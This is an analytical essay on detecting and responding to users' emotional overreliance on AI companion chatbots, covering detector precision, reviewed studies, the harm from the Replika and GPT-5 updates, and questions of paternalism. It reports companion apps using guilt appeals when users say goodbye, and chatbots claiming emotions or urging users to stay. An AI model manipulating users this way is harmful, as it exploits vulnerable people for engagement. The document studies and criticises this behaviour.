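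3. **Response.** The next time Owen asks whether to answer his sister's text, the chatbot asks what he is inclined to do, and why, before it gives a view.
4. **Check.** A month or two later, the company finds out whether Owen is any better off.

Checking whether the response works is the hardest part. The number of requests could fall because Owen had learned to word his questions differently or moved to another app, even if the response hadn't helped him. Some of the people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had changed how they spoke to their companions to avoid setting off safety responses. A better check would be a small randomised trial in which the company withholds the response from half of the people who cross the threshold, then asks everyone how confident they feel about their decisions and whom they have talked to lately. Withholding the response is defensible as long as nobody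 knows whether it helps.

The company would also have to keep asking after people stop using the system. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile moods during and after use, and that the risks may continue to develop after use ends. If a safeguard persuaded someone to give up a companion, the company might record a success and never learn that the person had a bad two weeks afterwards.

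### Matching the response to the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues, who built detectors for 14 kinds of reliance behaviour, suggest that systems should respond differently to different patterns, and only once a pattern recurs.

| Pattern | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Letting the AI judge one's feelings or choices | Ask for the person's own view first, or offer several possibilities in place of one answer |
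| Treating the AI as the only source of support, or as a replacement for people | Encourage the person to consider other sources of support |
| Distress about the relationship with the AI | Remind the person that the AI's behaviour, memory or personality may change |

They advise against combining the behaviours into a single overreliance score, because the behaviours have different causes. Owen needs practice making decisions, and a reminder that his chatbot's personality may change would not help him.

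These responses are mild and all let the relationship continue, but they could still go wrong. In the same study, a chatbot upset a woman by suggesting therapy she couldn't afford. Someone who already fears losing a companion may not feel better after hearing that it might change. Nguyen and colleagues offer the responses as design ideas and did not test them on anyone.

They also propose that a response should require more evidence the more intrusive it is and the more serious its consequences are. Asking Owen what he thinks would need less evidence than restricting his access or telling somebody else about him. They say automated detection should never be enough by itself for high-stakes responses.

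Some simple algebra shows why the rule makes sense. Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is overreliant, B the good that the response does to such a person, and H the harm it does to anyone else who receives it. The response does more good than harm on average only if

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H).

Suppose asking Owen about his own view would help him 20 times as much as it would annoy someone who didn't need the question. The company could then ask whenever p was above 1/21, or about 5%. If calling Owen's sister would help him only as much as it would humiliate someone wrongly flagged, p would have to exceed 50%. The company therefore has to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm relative to the benefit. These ratios are guesses, and nobody has measured B for any of the responses in the table.

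### Rare cases and false alarms

It is difficult to be sure that a particular user is overreliant when overreliance is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are overreliant. The 0.15% is OpenAI's weekly estimate for heightened emotional attachment, used here only for scale. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of overreliant users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Both detector rates are invented.

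| | Overreliant | Not overreliant |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 49,925 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 948,575 |

The detector's precision is 1,350 / (1,350 + 49,925), or 2.6%. It raises about 37 false alarms for every real case it catches, so even a mild response would do more good than harm overall only if it helped each overreliant user over 37 times as much as it harmed each user flagged by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

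Reducing false alarms would improve precision far more here than catching more real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and precision would rise to about 57%. If it instead caught all 1,500 real cases but still wrongly flagged 5% of other users, precision would rise only to 2.9%.

A test set can hide all this. On one like those of Nguyen and colleagues, with one real case to every four negatives, the detector with 5% false alarms would have a precision of

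0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.05) = 82%.

A company could truthfully advertise 82% for a detector that would be wrong 97 times out of 100 in use.

The *base rate*, here the share of users who are overreliant, also varies between products. If one in ten users of a companion app were overreliant, about two in three of the same detector's flags would be correct. A safeguard that worked tolerably on that app could be a nuisance on a general-purpose assistant if fewer of its users were overreliant.

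Waiting for a pattern to repeat would remove only some of the false alarms. If the detector's mistakes were pure chance, requiring a flag in each of two months would reduce false alarms from 49,925 to about 2,500 while keeping 1,215 of the real cases, and precision would be about 33%. But many mistakes would come from lasting habits. If Ruth's heroine asks the lighthouse keeper's widow every night whether to marry the harbour master, a detector that misreads the question in May will misread it in June. If a fifth of the people wrongly flagged were like Ruth, about 10,000 false alarms would remain however long the company waited.

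### Early detectors

In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tested a detector for *parasocial* relationships, or one-sided attachments to a character. The detector made no mistakes, but the test contained only 30 conversations. Claude wrote ten in which a user formed such an attachment, ten in which the chatbot merely flattered the user, and ten with neither. After each message, a Claude model judged five times whether the relationship was parasocial.

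When the researchers required all five judgments to agree, the detector flagged all ten parasocial conversations and none of the other 20. When three judgments were enough, it also flagged six of the ten flattering conversations. When one was enough, it flagged nine of the flattering conversations and three of the ordinary ones.

Twenty harmless conversations are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 harmless conversations and no false alarms.

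The detector also classified conversations after just over two messages on average. It classified one from the user's opening message alone, which ended "You're the only source I trust now." That message is worrying, but it doesn't show what role the chatbot had in the user's life. These conversations were written to be parasocial from the start, whereas Owen's probably began with an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

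*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tests SHIELD, a supervising model that reads an exchange and adds a warning if the chatbot's reply encourages over-attachment, isolation or similar problems. The researchers put 100 invented prompts to five chatbots. One of the researchers, who had experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 usable replies to be concerning. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 and wrongly flagged 22 acceptable replies, so 63% of its flags were correct. If only 0.15% of replies were concerning and SHIELD's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, under 2% of its flags would be correct.

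The paper reports that SHIELD reduced concerning content by 50% to 79%, depending on the chatbot. These figures count a problem as solved whenever SHIELD flagged the reply. No user saw the warnings, so the study can't show whether a warning would make anyone less attached.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid judging users by examining only the chatbot's side of a conversation. They look for eight behaviours, such as claiming emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and presenting itself as better than human company. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model checks the suspicious ones. On test replies labelled by a person, the two together had an average precision of 86% and found 76% of real cases.

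They then ran the detector on 10,066 replies from ordinary conversations with older ChatGPT models, and report that it flagged 1.5%. They report that the language model flagged only 0.4% when it checked every reply itself. The combined detector flags only what both stages flag, so its rate shouldn't be higher, and the two figures may have been swapped. In conversations from people with delusions, the detector flagged 14.9% of replies, and the flags came in runs. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. A company could therefore learn more from a run of flags than from a single one.

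Fiction caused problems here as well. In conversations that Replika users posted on Reddit, the language model flagged more than a quarter of the companion's replies for claiming to have a body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions, so a description of Ruth's widow trimming a lamp could probably be flagged too.

Akpinar and colleagues caution that a flag is not evidence of harm to any particular person, and that nobody should use flags to judge individual users or conversations. Their detector is a way to monitor a product. It could show that a new model had become clingier, but it couldn't distinguish Owen from Ruth. They leave the choice of response to future work.

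OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs of suicide or violence from one ChatGPT conversation to the next, are probably the closest thing to a role-aware safeguard already in wide use. In internal tests, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers produced with and without the summaries. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a system can keep track of warning signs without making ordinary use worse. But the summaries don't cover users' reliance on ChatGPT.

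### Harm from the safeguard itself

In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Harvard study of this update and of ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made the chatbot colder and less flattering. Julian De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

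| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The mentions of mental health included words such as "suicide" and "can't cope". These are signs in people's language rather than diagnoses, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are likely to be keener than most users. An uproar on a forum may also attract angry posts from people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. Even so, both updates reduced something safety researchers worry about, and both seem to have caused real distress.

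Some of the protest over GPT-5 was about GPT-4o, the model it replaced. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but Lee and colleagues note that GPT-4o disappeared with little warning. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, a researcher who analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o found that people mourned it much as they would a dead friend. OpenAI brought the model back for a time, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Days before that date, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own versions at home. These versions would presumably lack any protections OpenAI later added to ChatGPT.

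Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied objected to new guardrails. One called a companion "lobotomized", another felt mocked for oversharing, and a third had lost a way of managing daily life. Three interviewees thought the guardrails existed mainly to protect companies from liability. Several people liked Grok because it had fewer guardrails, so a strict safeguard may send people to a less careful company. One person, though, was pleased that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" after the update.

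A safeguard may do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. About half of the 13 interviewees had a history of trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent. Many said their companion met needs that the people around them did not. One interviewee, a family therapist, described their relationship with an AI as the most healing they had ever had. People like this may rely on a chatbot more than most, so a detector would be more likely to flag them. If the chatbot then became distant, they would have less to fall back on than someone like Owen, whose sister still texts him.

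Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, count safety interventions, updates and shutdowns among the events that can end a relationship with an AI. They report that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships should end. A company could give notice, let people save their conversations and make changes gradually. These steps would not prevent grief, but they might keep users from feeling that someone has vanished overnight.

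In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange offers an explanation of why these changes are troubling. A relationship with an AI companion has three parties, because the provider controls what the companion is. Lange argues that the relationship therefore lacks some conditions that the norms of personal relationships presuppose. Even the mildest safeguard involves this kind of control. If Owen's chatbot starts asking for his opinion first, that is because the company has decided that his confidant should treat him differently. He might be grateful, or he might feel that the chatbot had been keeping count.

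### Who decides what is unhealthy?

A safeguard that acts on Owen's supposed interests without his asking could be called paternalistic. Many adults ask a priest or a parent about every decision without a company intervening. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern overreliance can involve assumptions about how people ought to find support and whom they should be close to.

How serious the charge of paternalism is depends on how the system responds. Locking Owen's account is more serious than asking what he thinks, because he can ignore a question, though he might reasonably resent hearing it every night. Overreliance can also damage the judgment that an opponent of paternalism wants to respect. If Owen has lost the ability to decide alone, a question that makes him practise may leave him freer than silence would. But a company could say that anyone whose choices it disliked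 had lost this ability, so it needs better evidence than its own disapproval.

There is no obvious authority on when a company should intervene. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements that researchers use to detect dependence. A company that relied on those statements would leave most of these users alone, but if it relied on how they described themselves, it might intervene with people who were quite content. Nguyen and colleagues want relevant experts and users, particularly those the interventions would affect, to help set the thresholds.

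Owen could also set the threshold himself. On a good day, he might tell the chatbot to push back if he asks it for decisions more than three days a week. This would answer most of the objection that the safeguard is paternalistic. It would also make the detector more accurate, because people who turn on such a setting are probably more likely than others to have a problem. If one in five of them did, the invented detector's precision would be 82%, the same as on the test set. But Owen may never turn the setting on, and if he does, he can turn it off as soon as the chatbot starts to push back.

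Leaving the decision to the company creates a conflict of interest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps. Five of the six used emotionally manipulative messages, such as guilt appeals, when users said goodbye, and these messages significantly increased engagement. A company that profits when people stay has a reason to set its threshold so high that the safeguard almost never responds, and it could use the false-alarm problem as an excuse. Outsiders could judge that excuse better if companies had to publish how many people their safeguards flagged, what the system did next and whether it helped.

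Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that companies can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that users shape their own conversations. They hold someone responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce it. A novelist can't observe readers or change copies already sold, while the developer of an online game can observe players and issue updates. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time, so it has more responsibility than either, even if it can't predict a particular reply.

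They add that companies choose designs that make it harder to tell fiction from reality, such as a chatbot that tells a user how much it missed them the day before. Ruth and Owen read almost exactly that message at nine o'clock.

This argument seems to reward ignorance, since a company that never looked at how people used its product would foresee less. Voinea and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that some risks are predictable without monitoring. A company knows that some users will become attached, even if it doesn't know which ones. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, although they don't develop this point. After Replika and GPT-4o, any company can foresee that a sudden change will cause grief, so it is responsible for that harm as well. Voinea and colleagues also hold that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, a company may have to withdraw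 its product, which would protect future users but harm some current ones.

### Changing the system for everyone

A company can take reasonable steps without finding out who is overreliant. Voinea and colleagues list several that apply to all users, including less human-like language, less memory and personalisation, and a display of how often someone uses the chatbot. Users would lose very little from some changes. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companions' well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. A company could stop this for all users. It could also stop companions from using guilt to keep users from saying goodbye. China's draft rules would have required much the same, since they barred emotional companionship services from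 putting any hurdles in the way of a user who wanted to leave, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

Changes like these can reach far more people than a detector. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about one more person in 23 showed a possible sign of dependency with warm versions of a chatbot than with cold ones. In a service with a million users, that would be about 43,000 people, compared with the 1,350 real cases that the invented detector finds. The comparison is rough, because the sign was weak evidence of dependency and the participants were volunteers who had not chosen their chatbots. Still, a small effect on everyone can outweigh a large effect on the few people a detector identifies.

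Safeguards that are on by default suit general-purpose assistants especially well. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that emotional support often begins by accident, while someone is using an assistant for another task, and that rules aimed only at companion apps will miss it. Someone who goes to ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet will not think to turn on a setting for overreliance.

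A colder chatbot can also do harm. In the same trial, people were more likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version than to any other. Ruth would lose the affectionate widow who makes her serial worth writing, and a limit on memory would make the chatbot forget the plot. The company could exempt fiction from these limits, but then Owen could get around them by asking for a fictional character who gives advice.

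Less warmth would also do little about Owen's main problem, since a brisk chatbot could still make his decisions for him. The company would need a different default for that, such as offering two or three options with reasons whenever anyone asks about a personal choice. This rule would affect Owen more than most people because he would encounter it every night, while they would encounter it about once a month and hardly notice. The company wouldn't have to count how often anyone asks.

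The company could test such a default by giving it to a random half of new users and, six months later, asking both halves about their friends and decisions. Starting with new users would avoid repeating the problem with the Replika update, since they would not have grown attached to the old version. But Owen is an existing user, so his chatbot would not change.
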